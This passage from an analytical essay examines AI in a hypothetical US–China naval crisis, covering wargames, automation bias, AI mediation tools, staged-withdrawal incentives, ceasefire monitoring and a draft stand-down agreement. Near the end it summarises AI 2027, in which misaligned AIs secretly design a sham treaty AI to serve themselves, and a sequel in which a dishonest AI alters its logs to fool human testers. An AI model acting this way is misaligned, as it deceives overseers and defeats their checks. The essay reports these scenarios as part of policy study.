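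The military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Manson worries that the process before that decision now moves too fast for people to cross-check. A rough calculation supports her. If an analyst needed ten minutes to check a target, checking 1,000 a day would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 would take more than 100.

Late in February an American missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that officials had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that some of their computer systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. They have a reasonable case, because the military mostly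 uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and the school was a fixed site of the kind officers select in advance. But a faster system also uses any outdated information in its files, and gives people less time to notice it.

Outsiders know far less about how China's military uses AI. Two researchers told Euronews (*AI on the battlefield*, 2026) that no public information suggests China has integrated AI into its military in any way. That claim is probably too strong. Swaine writes that both governments already use AI to speed up strategic decisions, and *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from Georgetown University, reviewed 343 AI-related contracts from the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies. These contracts show what the military wanted, but not what its officers rely on. Claims from private Chinese companies are no more conclusive. MizarVision, for example, advertises that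 it located American weapons in the Middle East before the Iran war, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that it names neither its clients nor its data sources.

Unless American officials know more from secret sources, they would have to guess in a crisis whether a Chinese move came from Xi, an officer or software.

### What people did in the games

Wargames with human players give some idea of how officials would behave around such systems. In the RAND Corporation's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020), players commanded forces that included autonomous weapons in a future conflict pitting the United States and its allies against China and North Korea. Some players gave their machines more freedom to act in order to show resolve, and the speed of these systems then led to inadvertent escalation. It was a single exploratory game, so it shows how such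 escalation could happen but not how often.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), an article for Vox, describes a more recent game in which the players were more careful. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran it in Washington in autumn 2025 with political staffers and China specialists as players. Keating and his group played the senior generals advising Xi during a standoff over Taiwan. A naval commander asked permission to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The hub had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. The group agreed, on condition that a person give the final order before it fired. A few days later it malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing several people and bringing the two countries to the brink of all-out war.

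The malfunction was scripted, so the game provides no estimate of how likely one is. The players' choices are more informative. Every group kept a person in control of firing, however dangerous the crisis became. The players may also have found the 95 percent figure more reassuring than they should have. Suppose that one in 100 approaching aircraft is attacking, and that the system judges both attackers and harmless aircraft correctly 95 percent of the time. Out of 10,000 aircraft, it would correctly flag 95 attackers and wrongly flag 495 harmless ones, so only 16 percent of its alarms would be real.

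*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a December 2023 game in which George Mason University tested an AI adviser directly. Nine people played the committee of deputies that prepares decisions for the US president, and GPT-4 separately played the same nine roles. Staff at the university's National Security Institute played China and responded to each committee separately. The game adapted a Hoover scenario and began much like Keating's, so it is not entirely independent of Keating's. An American destroyer had broken down near Taiwan, Chinese coast guard ships had surrounded it, and one of them had fired on a helicopter sent to help.

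Over three turns of about 40 minutes each, the human committee took a harder line than GPT-4. It authorised lethal force, if necessary, to reach the destroyer, ordered a cyber operation against Chinese jamming, and decided to escort merchant ships through the strait. It also said the United States would defend Taiwan's main island, but privately ruled out force to protect the small islands of Kinmen and Matsu. GPT-4 recommended defensive measures, limited sanctions and extensive diplomacy, and never proposed escorts.

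China backed down when it faced the humans, but when it faced GPT-4 it invaded Kinmen and Matsu and kept up its blockade in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan. This suggests that a cautious adviser can be dangerous, but it is the result of one game, and the people playing China were Americans who were not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. Real Chinese leaders might have met the escorts with force. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and newer models have been far more willing to escalate in some games played between models.

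GPT-4's answers included ideas that the human deputies had missed, including plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid and a campaign to counter Chinese propaganda. The deputies said afterwards that they would have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if a staff member or an AI assistant had raised them during the game. GPT-4 also left some questions unanswered, so someone would have had to check its answers for omissions.

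*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a Carnegie Endowment exercise in which experts on technology and the region thought through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, without playing out a full game. When offered an imaginary AI assistant, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. One said its presence would be like having Henry Kissinger at the table. The experts thought an assistant could break up groupthink by suggesting neglected options, or make it worse if everyone deferred to the assistant.

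Chivvis and Kavanagh also warn that the Defense Department would probably build the best AI adviser because it has more money for AI than the State Department. That adviser might favour military options without anyone intending it, and a president who relied on it alone would get mostly the Defense Department's view.

### Does AI leave leaders less time?

Many analysts expect AI to shorten the time leaders have to make decisions. *Midway to Milliseconds*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that AI-enabled warfare will also speed up misperception and make it harder to tell who did what. A common comparison, which Keating takes from Paul Scharre of CNAS, is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 percent within minutes, then recovered in less than an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading and prices can recover,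 but military losses such as a sunken ship are permanent.

The Carnegie experts found several ways AI could slow leaders down. It produces more material for officials to read and check, and it makes them doubt what is real. In the blockade scenario, a fake video showed Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, and officials would have had to establish that it was false while the public demanded a response. Admiral Frank Bradley heads Special Operations Command, where the analyst in the Chinese ship affair worked. According to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), he says that faster AI analysis allows missions that were once impossible, but that AI-made deception is undermining leaders' confidence in digital information.

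Both sides of this dispute can be right, because one is describing how long the analysis takes and the other how long leaders have before they must act. Suppose leaders must act within 12 hours. Analysts need six hours to prepare their findings and two to check them, which leaves the leaders four hours to think. AI might cut the preparation to one hour but double the checking time to four, leaving the leaders seven hours. But if their rival also uses AI and can be ready to strike in six hours, the leaders have only one hour to think, even though their own staff work faster than before. The deadline matters more than the speed of the analysis, and a government only partly controls the deadline.

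*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear powers are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are more confident that their weapons would survive a first attack.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* questions whether AI is destabilising at all. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security advised a fictional nuclear power whose rival was threatening its ally. CSIS randomly split them into two groups. One group had an intelligence estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other did not know. Everything else was the same, including the rival's moves, which the organisers had scripted to escalate steadily over three rounds.

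The two groups barely differed. In the first round, more than 60 percent of each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions, and nobody relied on military action alone. Both groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation in the later rounds. But in the third round, after the rival had launched widespread conventional attacks, players who did not know about its AI chose harder conventional strikes than those who did, and described this as escalating in order to de-escalate.

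CSIS treats the lack of difference as evidence against the fear that AI makes crises more dangerous. The experiment is too small to support that, because with about 15 people in each group it could reliably detect only a very large difference. CSIS also made at least six comparisons, so the one significant result could be due to chance. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 26 percent chance that at least one would look significant. The players also talked within their groups, so one persuasive person could have changed several answers.

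The CSIS games varied only what players knew about their rival's AI. No player had an AI adviser pressing a recommendation, and none had to respond at machine speed. The games therefore provide almost no evidence against the fear that AI will hurry leaders. They do offer weak evidence that secrecy about military AI makes the early stages of a war more violent, and American officials would probably face such secrecy from China.

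Players in the CSIS games also noticed that wars are rare, so a system trained on past events would tend to treat extra reconnaissance flights as routine, which they usually are. This is a fair reply to the worry that any algorithm would be quick to recommend force, but the same tendency would make the system slow to recognise a real surprise attack.

### Why people believe the machine

A person who can overrule an AI may still not do so. The evidence on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, comes mostly from studies of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to trust it too much, and this tendency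 levelled off among those who knew most. Many senior officials have presumably used a chatbot without studying how one works, which would put them close to the group most prone to trusting AI too much.

Other research from early 2026 supports this. Another Defense One article (2026) reports that Wharton School researchers found that people using LLMs spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The article also describes a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence. The people studied were not making decisions about war. Higher stakes might make officials more careful, though fatigue and a deadline would tend to make them less so.

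The Carnegie experts were sceptical, but they knew they were at a workshop about AI. The officers who received the report about the Chinese ship had less reason to be suspicious, because it looked like any other report. Distrusting chatbots doesn't help someone who can't tell that a sentence came from one. Training officials to be sceptical will therefore do little good unless every AI-generated claim keeps a visible label and a link to its sources as it moves up the chain of command.

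People may judge the other side's machines more harshly than their own. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon had accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. If that holds for real officials, a government that truthfully blamed its software for an accident would be more likely to face retaliation than one that blamed a human operator. It would then have a reason to hide its AI's role just when the other side most needed to know about it.

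### Rules for an adviser after the collision

These findings suggest that an AI adviser should show rival explanations, state how confident it is, flag what the other side may be seeing, and impose a delay before irreversible acts. Each of these rules would help after the collision on day 3 of the invented crisis, but each would also have drawbacks if the collision turned out to be the start of an attack.

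An adviser in Washington that followed the first two rules might give officials a table like this one, in which the percentages are invented.

| Explanation | Estimate | Evidence that would raise the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A fault or a misjudged turn | 75% | An error in the destroyer's steering log, or a late turn on the radar tracks |
| One captain rammed the other without orders | 20% | Angry radio exchanges beforehand, with nothing unusual elsewhere |
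| Beijing ordered the collision to open an attack | 5% | Chinese missile units leaving their bases before the collision |

The last column matters most. More Chinese cutters would rush to help a damaged ship whatever had caused the collision, so their arrival should hardly change the estimates, even though it would alarm Washington. But if missile units were ten times as likely to have moved before an ordered attack as before either kind of unplanned collision, evidence that they had moved would raise the probability of an ordered attack from 5 to 34 percent.

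If the attack is real, this rule gives officials a comfortable reason to dismiss it. In October 1973 Israeli intelligence explained Egypt's preparations for war as an exercise until hours before the attack. An enemy who knew how the adviser worked could also plant evidence for the harmless explanation, such as a faked distress call. The adviser should therefore keep showing the worst explanation, however unlikely, and list simple precautions that make sense under all three explanations, such as getting the injured off the ship and moving the other destroyers further apart.

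Reliable probabilities are hard to produce for a US–China crisis. A forecaster's "5 percent" is trustworthy if events given that probability have happened about 5 percent of the time, and nobody has a record of hundreds of US–China collisions to check it against. LLMs also give different answers when someone repeats a question, as Jensen and colleagues found. Officials could run an AI adviser many times and see the whole range of its answers, which might be 2 to 30 percent. The adviser should also state how many independent sources it has, since ten reports based on the same drone video are one source. But a president who sees "2 to 30 percent" may wait for a better figure that never comes, and the delay would help an attacker.

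The third rule applies to every option as well as to the collision itself. Suppose American planners want to send two more destroyers and several reconnaissance aircraft. The adviser would add that Beijing may already regard the collision as an attack and take the reinforcements for a second wave. The CSIS players similarly worried that automated warning systems might not be able to tell a signal of resolve from preparations to fight. An adviser in Beijing would have the simpler job of warning Chinese leaders how their silence looks in Washington and suggesting a one-sentence reply.

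The details deserve little confidence because a model's account of Chinese thinking may reflect American assumptions, as happened when Americans played China at George Mason University. A president who worries about how precautions look may also leave ships exposed when an attack is coming.

The last rule is a delay before acts that nobody can take back, such as sinking a ship, attacking a Chinese military network or publicly accusing Xi of ordering the collision. A crew under fire could still defend itself at once. How much certainty should override the delay depends on what waiting costs. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *L* the extra harm from waiting if it is, *W* the harm from striking China by mistake, and *q* the chance that the wait would reveal the mistake. Waiting is better when

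(1 − *p*)*qW* > *pL*.

Suppose *W* is 100, *q* is one half and waiting would cost little, so that *L* is 10. Leaders should wait unless they are more than 83 percent sure of an attack. If waiting could cost them the fleet and *L* is also 100, the threshold falls to 33 percent. At 5 percent they should wait in either case. At 34 percent, after news of the missile units, they should still wait if the fleet is safe, but if it is exposed, the formula just favours striking. These are invented numbers and real leaders would argue about all of them, but they would at least be arguing about the right things. (The calculation is much harsher when missiles may already be in the air.)

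The ship affair shows how useful a short pause can be, since a closer look at the evidence was enough to stop the boarding. But an enemy that knew Washington always waited two hours could plan to do as much damage as possible in that time. Keeping the length secret would make this harder, but it would also lose some of the benefit, because Chinese commanders would have less reason to strike first if they knew that no American strike could come for two hours. The two governments could announce that a delay exists and keep its length secret. Beijing might still see the announcement as weakness, as the China team at George Mason saw GPT-4's restraint.

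## Drafting terms and making them hold

If Washington and Beijing hold their fire after the collision, they still need terms that both will sign and keep. AI has done fairly well at drafting compromises for ordinary people, but it has hardly any record with governments. It could also monitor whether the ships withdraw as agreed, though monitoring only helps if the deal makes cheating unattractive.

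### Wording that a divided group will accept

The best-known system for finding agreement is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. An LLM drafts perhaps 32 statements that might express common ground. A second model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The program treats these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the top drafts. The members rank them and criticise the winner, and the machine writes revised versions for another vote. One question takes about 15 minutes.

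The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The margin was modest, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a review, puts the share who preferred the AI's statements at just over 56 percent. But the machine took seconds rather than minutes, and the groups ended up less divided than they began. When the developers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most. They also replicated the findings with a representative sample of the British public.

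Critics mostly object to the system's aim. The review cites Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which people reason together but need not reach consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that choosing a target and a voting rule already involves taking a view of what discussion is for. Tessler and colleagues partly concede this. Their machine at first weighted minorities in proportion to their numbers, but gave them too much weight after processing the criticisms, and designers could deliberately change the voting rule to favour a minority.

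If only the two governments voted, one draft would beat another only if both preferred it, and every other contest would end in a 1–1 tie. The election could discard drafts that Washington and Beijing both like less than some alternative, but it could not choose between a draft that suits Washington and one that suits Beijing. Most of their disagreement would be over that choice.

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, tried related methods during a war. Between April and July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders answered questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers. One of the two scoring rules gave each answer the lowest level of support it had in any group:

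*a*<sub>min</sub>(*s*) = min<sub>*G*</sub> *a*(*s*, *G*),

where *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*. An answer with 95 percent support on one side and 40 percent on the other scores 40, so it loses to one with 60 percent on both, and the larger group can't outvote the smaller. An LLM turned the best answers into clear statements, experts reviewed them, and the participants voted again. Every final statement, including joint demands to world leaders, had at least 84 percent support on each side.

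That figure is impressive for the months after October 2023, but the participants had chosen peacebuilding as their work, and none of them could order a ceasefire. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study, not research, and had little chance to compare it with other methods. The United Nations has run more than 60 dialogues on the same platform, Remesh, since 2020, including one during ceasefire talks in Libya. A human mediator can learn from these dialogues what the public would accept, but that matters less in a crisis that a few leaders must settle within days.

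### Improving a deal that both sides have already made

An experiment at Stanford University comes closer to diplomacy, because both sides gave the AI confidential information. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a fictional web address. In half of the experiment, the pairs kept whatever deal they reached. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted.

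Both people accepted the AI's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87 percent. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. The AI added practical details that people had mostly left out, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Average satisfaction was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the pairs without the AI.

The timing probably matters as much as the AI. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it until the price is fixed, because the seller could charge more, but can mention it much more safely afterwards. Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment in which suppliers recommended the buyer's preferred location 94 percent of the time after winning, but only 42 percent of the time when asked before the auction. Older software for improving finished deals did far worse than GPT-4.1. It made the two sides reopen their negotiation, whereas GPT-4.1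 wrote the new terms itself. In one study of the older software, only 21 of 163 pairs whose deals left room for improvement improved them.

Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of an interview, which the other pairs didn't get, and nobody measured whether the new terms were worth anything. The reasoning is also weaker for rival governments. Unlike a buyer and a seller, who can expect a court to uphold the price and may never bargain again, Washington and Beijing have no court to rely on and would bargain again within weeks. If Chinese officials admitted to the AI that their cutters were short of fuel, that secret would still be useful to the Americans after the deal.

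The method therefore seems best for details that give neither side an advantage. Once leaders had agreed that the inspections would stop and the warships would leave, an AI could ask each side about radio frequencies, injured sailors and ships in need of a tow.

### Drafts for real wars

In actual wars, researchers and officials have mainly used AI to prepare one side or a human mediator for negotiations. The Futures Lab at CSIS, which has Pentagon funding, is one of the most active groups. For *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, its researchers gave an LLM the full text of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 articles about possible talks between Russia and Ukraine. The program searched these documents for relevant passages before answering, which makes it less likely to invent facts. The researchers asked it about past agreements and likely obstacles, then asked for three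 possible settlements.

| Draft | Main terms | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Ceasefire and withdrawal of Russian forces | No security guarantees or monitoring |
| Moderate | A buffer zone, monitoring, a non-aggression pact and Ukrainian neutrality | Ukraine would not recover all its land |
| Ambitious | Full withdrawal, accountability for war crimes and a mutual defence pact | The pact would be between Ukraine and Russia |

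The drafts have the right headings for a peace agreement, but the "minimal" version would require Russia to give up most of what it was fighting for and leave Ukraine with nothing to stop Russia from invading again. The proposed defence pact with the invader is even stranger. CSIS asked the model for another version and recommends such drafts as material for experts to work on. *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* (CSIS, November 2025) compares the actual American plan with the lab's surveys of experts on the war, which is a better test of what the parties might accept.

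Models can also misread the vocabulary. When the lab asked one about "deterrence in the Arctic", it wrote about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs, according to Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025). A military reader would catch that mistake immediately, but a subtler one, such as confusing "inspection" with "search", could end up in a signed text.

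The Belfer Center at Harvard launched a broader project, MOVE 37, in February 2026. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) describes its plans for research agents, live transcription, dashboards that track each party's position, and places to rehearse a strategy. Charlie Posniak, one of the researchers, warned that an LLM can't do this alone, partly because parties deliberately misrepresent what they want. A dashboard of stated positions would therefore include many that are false.

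Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has built his own assistant from an open-source program called NanoClaw. It keeps speeches, transcripts and other material, much of it his own, in a searchable database. But he says "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability" (quoted in Karishma Vaswani's column *Can AI broker peace?* in The Star). The Belfer Center (2025) imagines the US State Department using a similar tool during a standoff in the South China Sea. The AI detects that Chinese propaganda outlets haven't yet reported the incident, so there is still time to settle it quietly, and staff use AI to draft the messages.

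Officials also say they have used AI in real negotiations. On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's envoy, said he uses it on drafts of a peace agreement with Ukraine. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (2026) reports that his example of a possible question was how to make the agreement reflect the Russian position more fully and argue for it better. He didn't name the models. In this role AI advises one side, and if Kyiv used it the same way, the two sides could produce longer and better-argued drafts without getting any closer to agreement.

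In April 2026, during the war with Iran, US Vice President JD Vance said that Iran's first ten-point proposal was "probably written by ChatGPT" and had gone straight in the garbage (Washington Examiner, *Vance attempts to clear up confusion around three Iran war peace proposals*). He offered no evidence, and the claim was a convenient insult. A second version, which he called "much more reasonable", came out of exchanges among American, Pakistani and Iranian negotiators, according to NDTV. A two-week ceasefire followed. Human mediation had limits too, as face-to-face talks in Islamabad ended days later without agreement (Castillo, Magdy and colleagues, 2026). Still, the episode suggests that officials can use even a suspicion of AI authorship to dismiss a text.

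All these systems help somebody draft or prepare. None of those used on Ukraine or Iran mediated between the warring governments.

### Can software broker a peace?

Vaswani argues that the next great diplomatic breakthrough will still need a person who can judge the mood in a room. Stefan Heumann, a German technology policy researcher quoted by Michigan Public, says that personal relationships between leaders can change the course of a negotiation and that AI can't replicate them. A president may accept a humiliating compromise because he trusts the person who brought it. The envoy may also be able to offer money, troops or a seat at a later conference. An AI can offer these only if a government supplies them.

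Jeffrey Seul, a mediator who has used LLMs in his work, said at a Harvard event in 2025 that they help to find blind spots but struggle when a conflict concerns sacred values (Belfer Center's *AI and the Future of Conflict Resolution*). Taiwan is close to being such a conflict for Beijing. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds conclude in *AI and the Future of Mediation* that AI should work under the mediator's control. They draw on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, whose main concerns were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation.

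One reply is that speed can matter more than rapport. Mark Freeman, who runs the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a peace organisation in Spain, argues that the period in which talks can help is often very short, because conflicts become entrenched after heavy bloodshed. He finds that quick framework agreements often work better than long, comprehensive talks, and thinks AI could make them quicker. But an IFIT study from July 2025 found that all the major LLMs gave dangerous advice on conflict resolution. Those models are now old, but faster talks would not help if the AI's advice were still bad.

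Andrew Moore of CNAS expects that AIs may eventually start a negotiation and leave people to settle the final pieces. Between Washington and Beijing, those are likely to be the terms on which a leader's reputation depends.

A better reply is that someone with authority, such as a respected head of government, could present terms that an AI had helped to write. In 1962 the two superpowers could accept proposals from U Thant because he spoke for the United Nations, and it would hardly have mattered if a machine had drafted them. Personal relationships are also less dependable than the objection implies. In 2001 the American ambassador knew senior Chinese officers personally and still couldn't get anyone to talk to him. The objection is decisive against an AI broker working alone, but it is weak against an AI that drafts terms for a human broker.

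Heumann also points out that the 1938 Munich agreement, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Nazi Germany, looked like de-escalation but led to catastrophe. Either kind of mediator therefore has to ask what each side could do with the terms afterwards.

### Four steps instead of one

Even good terms fail if one side would gain by breaking them, which bargaining theory calls the commitment problem. Suppose China and the United States agree to withdraw their ships all at once. A side that cheats, perhaps by keeping its ships in place after its rival's have left, gains 10. If caught, it loses continued peace, which is worth 3 to each side. Each side would gain more than it lost by cheating, so neither can trust the other. Splitting the deal into steps can reduce this problem.

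Suppose the two sides now withdraw in four equal steps, each starting only after both have completed the one before. A side that cheats on any single step gains 2.5 but loses continued peace, which is worth 3, so both do better by complying. In general, if cheating on the whole deal would gain *g* and continued peace is worth *V*, the deal needs more than *g*/*V* steps. Here *g*/*V* is about 3.3, so the withdrawal needs at least four steps.

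The result depends on quick and reliable detection. If the other side notices a breach with probability *d*, a cheater gains on average whenever 2.5 is more than 3*d*, so the monitor has to catch at least 83 percent of breaches. If it catches them all but takes so long that a cheater can break two steps first, the gain is 5 and the deal fails again. With eight steps, each would be worth only 1.25 to a cheater, and the monitor would have to catch only about 42 percent of breaches. But eight steps take twice as long, which leaves more time for another accident.

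The steps must also be equal in value, which is hard to arrange at sea. An American destroyer withdrawn to Guam would need about three days to return at 20 knots, while a Chinese cutter withdrawn to a mainland port could be back within hours. If the two sides pulled back equal numbers of ships, Washington would give up more with each step. An AI could compare thousands of possible schedules and suggest a fairer one, perhaps withdrawing several cutters for each destroyer or keeping the cutters in port longer, but the governments would still argue about what each ship was worth.

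The last step of a staged withdrawal can make the whole agreement fail. If one side keeps the agreement only because its rival still has ships to withdraw, it loses nothing by cheating once they have gone. The rival can foresee this and will refuse to complete the last step, which gives the first side a reason to cheat on the step before it, and so on back to the beginning. Something valuable to both sides therefore has to continue after the ships leave, such as trade or a planned summit that either government could cancel.

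### What a monitor could see

Moore thinks AI could help to monitor ceasefires and analyse satellite images. Around Taiwan it would have plenty of data. Large merchant ships broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio, and many aircraft do something similar. Radar satellites can detect ships at night and through cloud. An AI could combine these sources, identify a ship that had stopped in an odd place, and request a closer image much faster than a team of analysts could.

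But warships can switch off their broadcasts, and anyone with the right equipment can fake them. Satellites also leave gaps. If six hours pass between images, a ship moving at 20 knots can travel 120 nautical miles unseen. The table shows a possible four-step withdrawal from the invented crisis.

| Step | What an AI monitor could verify | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chinese cutters stop inspecting merchant ships, and American warships keep their distance | Whether merchant ships sail to Taiwan without stopping, and how close the warships come | Threats to shipping companies by telephone, or inspections in Chinese ports |
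| 2. Half of the cutters and the nearest destroyers leave | The number, size and course of large ships | Fishing boats that take over the cutters' work, and submarines |
| 3. The remaining cutters, the carrier group and the extra aircraft leave | The carrier's position, and empty places at airfields | Small drones, aircraft flying without broadcasts, and missiles that can reach the area from far away |
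| 4. Both sides return their forces to normal alert | Vehicles going back to their bases, and fewer flights | Orders, the readiness of crews indoors, and intruders still inside computer networks |

The monitor performs worse in later steps, which is awkward because a government then has less left to bargain with. It also detects movement but can't tell what the movement is for. A cutter beside a tanker may be inspecting it or helping with an engine fire, and somebody would have to ask which.

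False alarms are as dangerous as missed breaches. Suppose the monitor wrongly reports a violation in 5 percent of its checks. With two countries and four steps there are eight checks, so if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34 percent. A deal that collapsed at the first alarm would fail about a third of the time even if both governments complied fully. The first response to an alarm should therefore be to pause and ask about it.

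Each side would also distrust the other's satellite images. The monitor could take images from both and show where they disagreed, but it shouldn't need both to confirm a breach, since a side that was cheating could then block every finding by withholding its images.

### A treaty that enforces itself

*AI 2027*, in which two superintelligences settle an arms race, proposes a way to avoid relying on monitors and promises indefinitely. The two national AIs would jointly design a new AI that always obeys the treaty, or that pursues a compromise between the two countries' interests. The new AI would then replace both of them on all their computers. *AI 2027* argues that developers who can make a superintelligence follow their written instructions can make it follow a treaty.

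The two countries would replace their systems gradually while watching each other. If one defected when the replacement was 30 percent complete, it would have to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that ran the treaty AI and all of its rival's infrastructure at the same time. Secret data centres would not protect it, because once the treaty AI ran most of its systems, those systems would be bound to find and expose the hidden centres. The authors conclude that both open and secret cheating would be extremely risky, and that neither side would need to trust the other.

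This improves on an ordinary withdrawal in one respect, because each step directly weakens the side that might cheat. If the two countries have equal infrastructure, a country that defects after replacing 30 percent of its own has 0.7 units on its side and 1.3 against it. But at 10 percent the balance is 0.9 to 1.1, which a surprise attack might overcome, so the protection is weakest at the start. The dangerous period would last longer if the countries were unequal. A country with twice its rival's infrastructure would outweigh all its opponents combined until it had replaced a quarter of its own. A count of computers also treats them as interchangeable, so a government could replace the ones that run its railways first and the ones that control its missiles last.

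The proposal also assumes that alignment has been solved, which it acknowledges nobody can do today. In the story that surrounds the proposal, the treaty AI is a sham that misaligned AIs designed to serve themselves. Testing might not reveal this. In the AI Futures Project's sequel, two AIs spend a week running hundreds of tests on each other, and the results look ambiguous to human scientists because the dishonest one has altered its logs. The sequel is fiction, but the developers of real monitoring tools also say their tools aren't reliable enough to depend on.

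Even a perfectly obedient AI would need a treaty with a clear meaning. Washington and Beijing have often kept the peace with wording that each could interpret differently, as with the "very sorry" letter of 2001. An AI enforcing such a text would have to choose one interpretation, holding one government to terms it never meant to accept.

Each side must also be able to see the replacement happen, which *AI 2027* calls tricky. Inspectors would have to know where nearly all the advanced chips were and which model each was running, and a government could keep the old model on a storage device and reload it later. In the sequel, the American government seriously considers a pause with China, then spends heavily on verification technology because a pause would not work without it.

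The premise that fails most clearly is that there would be enough time. *AI 2027* reaches its deal in 2029, after years of building and debate. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the same group's Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040. The invented Taiwan crisis goes from the first inspection to raised alerts in six days. Nobody could design, test and install a shared AI in that time, and two frightened governments would be foolish to try. If the idea ever becomes workable, it will be as a treaty made in peacetime.

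### A stand-down agreement for day 7

The two governments could sign a much shorter agreement the day after raising their alert levels. The draft below uses the four steps from the monitoring table, and the italics show how AI could help with each clause.

1. Nothing in this agreement changes either side's position on the status of Taiwan, or admits responsibility for the collision or the network failure. *Write.*
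2. From noon UTC on day 8, China's coast guard will not stop, board or divert merchant ships bound for Taiwan. American warships will stay at least 20 nautical miles from Chinese coast guard ships. Neither side will send more ships to the area. *Write, check.*
3. Both sides will withdraw the ships and aircraft listed in the annex on days 10 and 12, half on each day. *Write, check.*
4. Both sides will return their forces to the alert levels of day 2 by noon UTC on day 14. *Write, check in part.*
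5. Each side will preserve its records of the collision and the network failure. Experts from both countries will examine them and report within 30 days. *Write, check.*
6. A monitor that both sides have accepted will send its findings, with the evidence, to both at the same moment. No step begins until it has reported on the one before. *Write, check, enforce in part.*
7. If the monitor reports a breach, the next step will wait for up to 24 hours while officials talk. If they cannot resolve the matter, the injured side may reverse its own most recent step and no more. Either side may defend itself against an attack at any time. *Write, check, enforce in part.*
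8. The agreement lasts 30 days. Officials will meet by day 20 to discuss what replaces it. *Write.*

AI can help draft every clause, mainly by comparing the English and Chinese texts and looking for gaps. Clause 2, for instance, avoids the words "blockade", "quarantine" and "customs", so neither government has to accept the other's name for what happened. An AI might notice that the clause doesn't cover fishing boats acting on the coast guard's orders; Washington would want them included. Lawyers and political leaders would have to decide whether to fill that gap or leave it open so that both governments could sign.

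The enforcement is deliberately weak. Under clauses 6 and 7 the software can hold back the signal for the next step and start a 24-hour clock, but it can't send a warship back. A false alarm would therefore delay the withdrawal by a day. The limit on reversals keeps one disputed sighting from undoing the entire withdrawal, though a government that had been cheated twice would probably ignore the limit.

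Clause 4 is the weakest, for the reasons in the last row of the monitoring table. Each government might order its forces to stand down but keep some ready in case the other has not stood down. The two could compensate by letting each other's officers visit a few bases, but neither is likely to agree to that within a week of a collision.

The draft also leaves out Taiwan, whose coast guard would be in the same waters and whose trade is at stake. CSIS's study of Ukraine argues that a lasting peace needs a process that fully engages the country concerned. Beijing would refuse to sign a document that treated Taiwan's government as a party. Taipei could instead announce separately, at the same hour, that its ships would keep the same distances. An AI could check that the announcement matched the agreement, but American diplomats would have to persuade Taipei to make it.

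## Using AI near nuclear decisions

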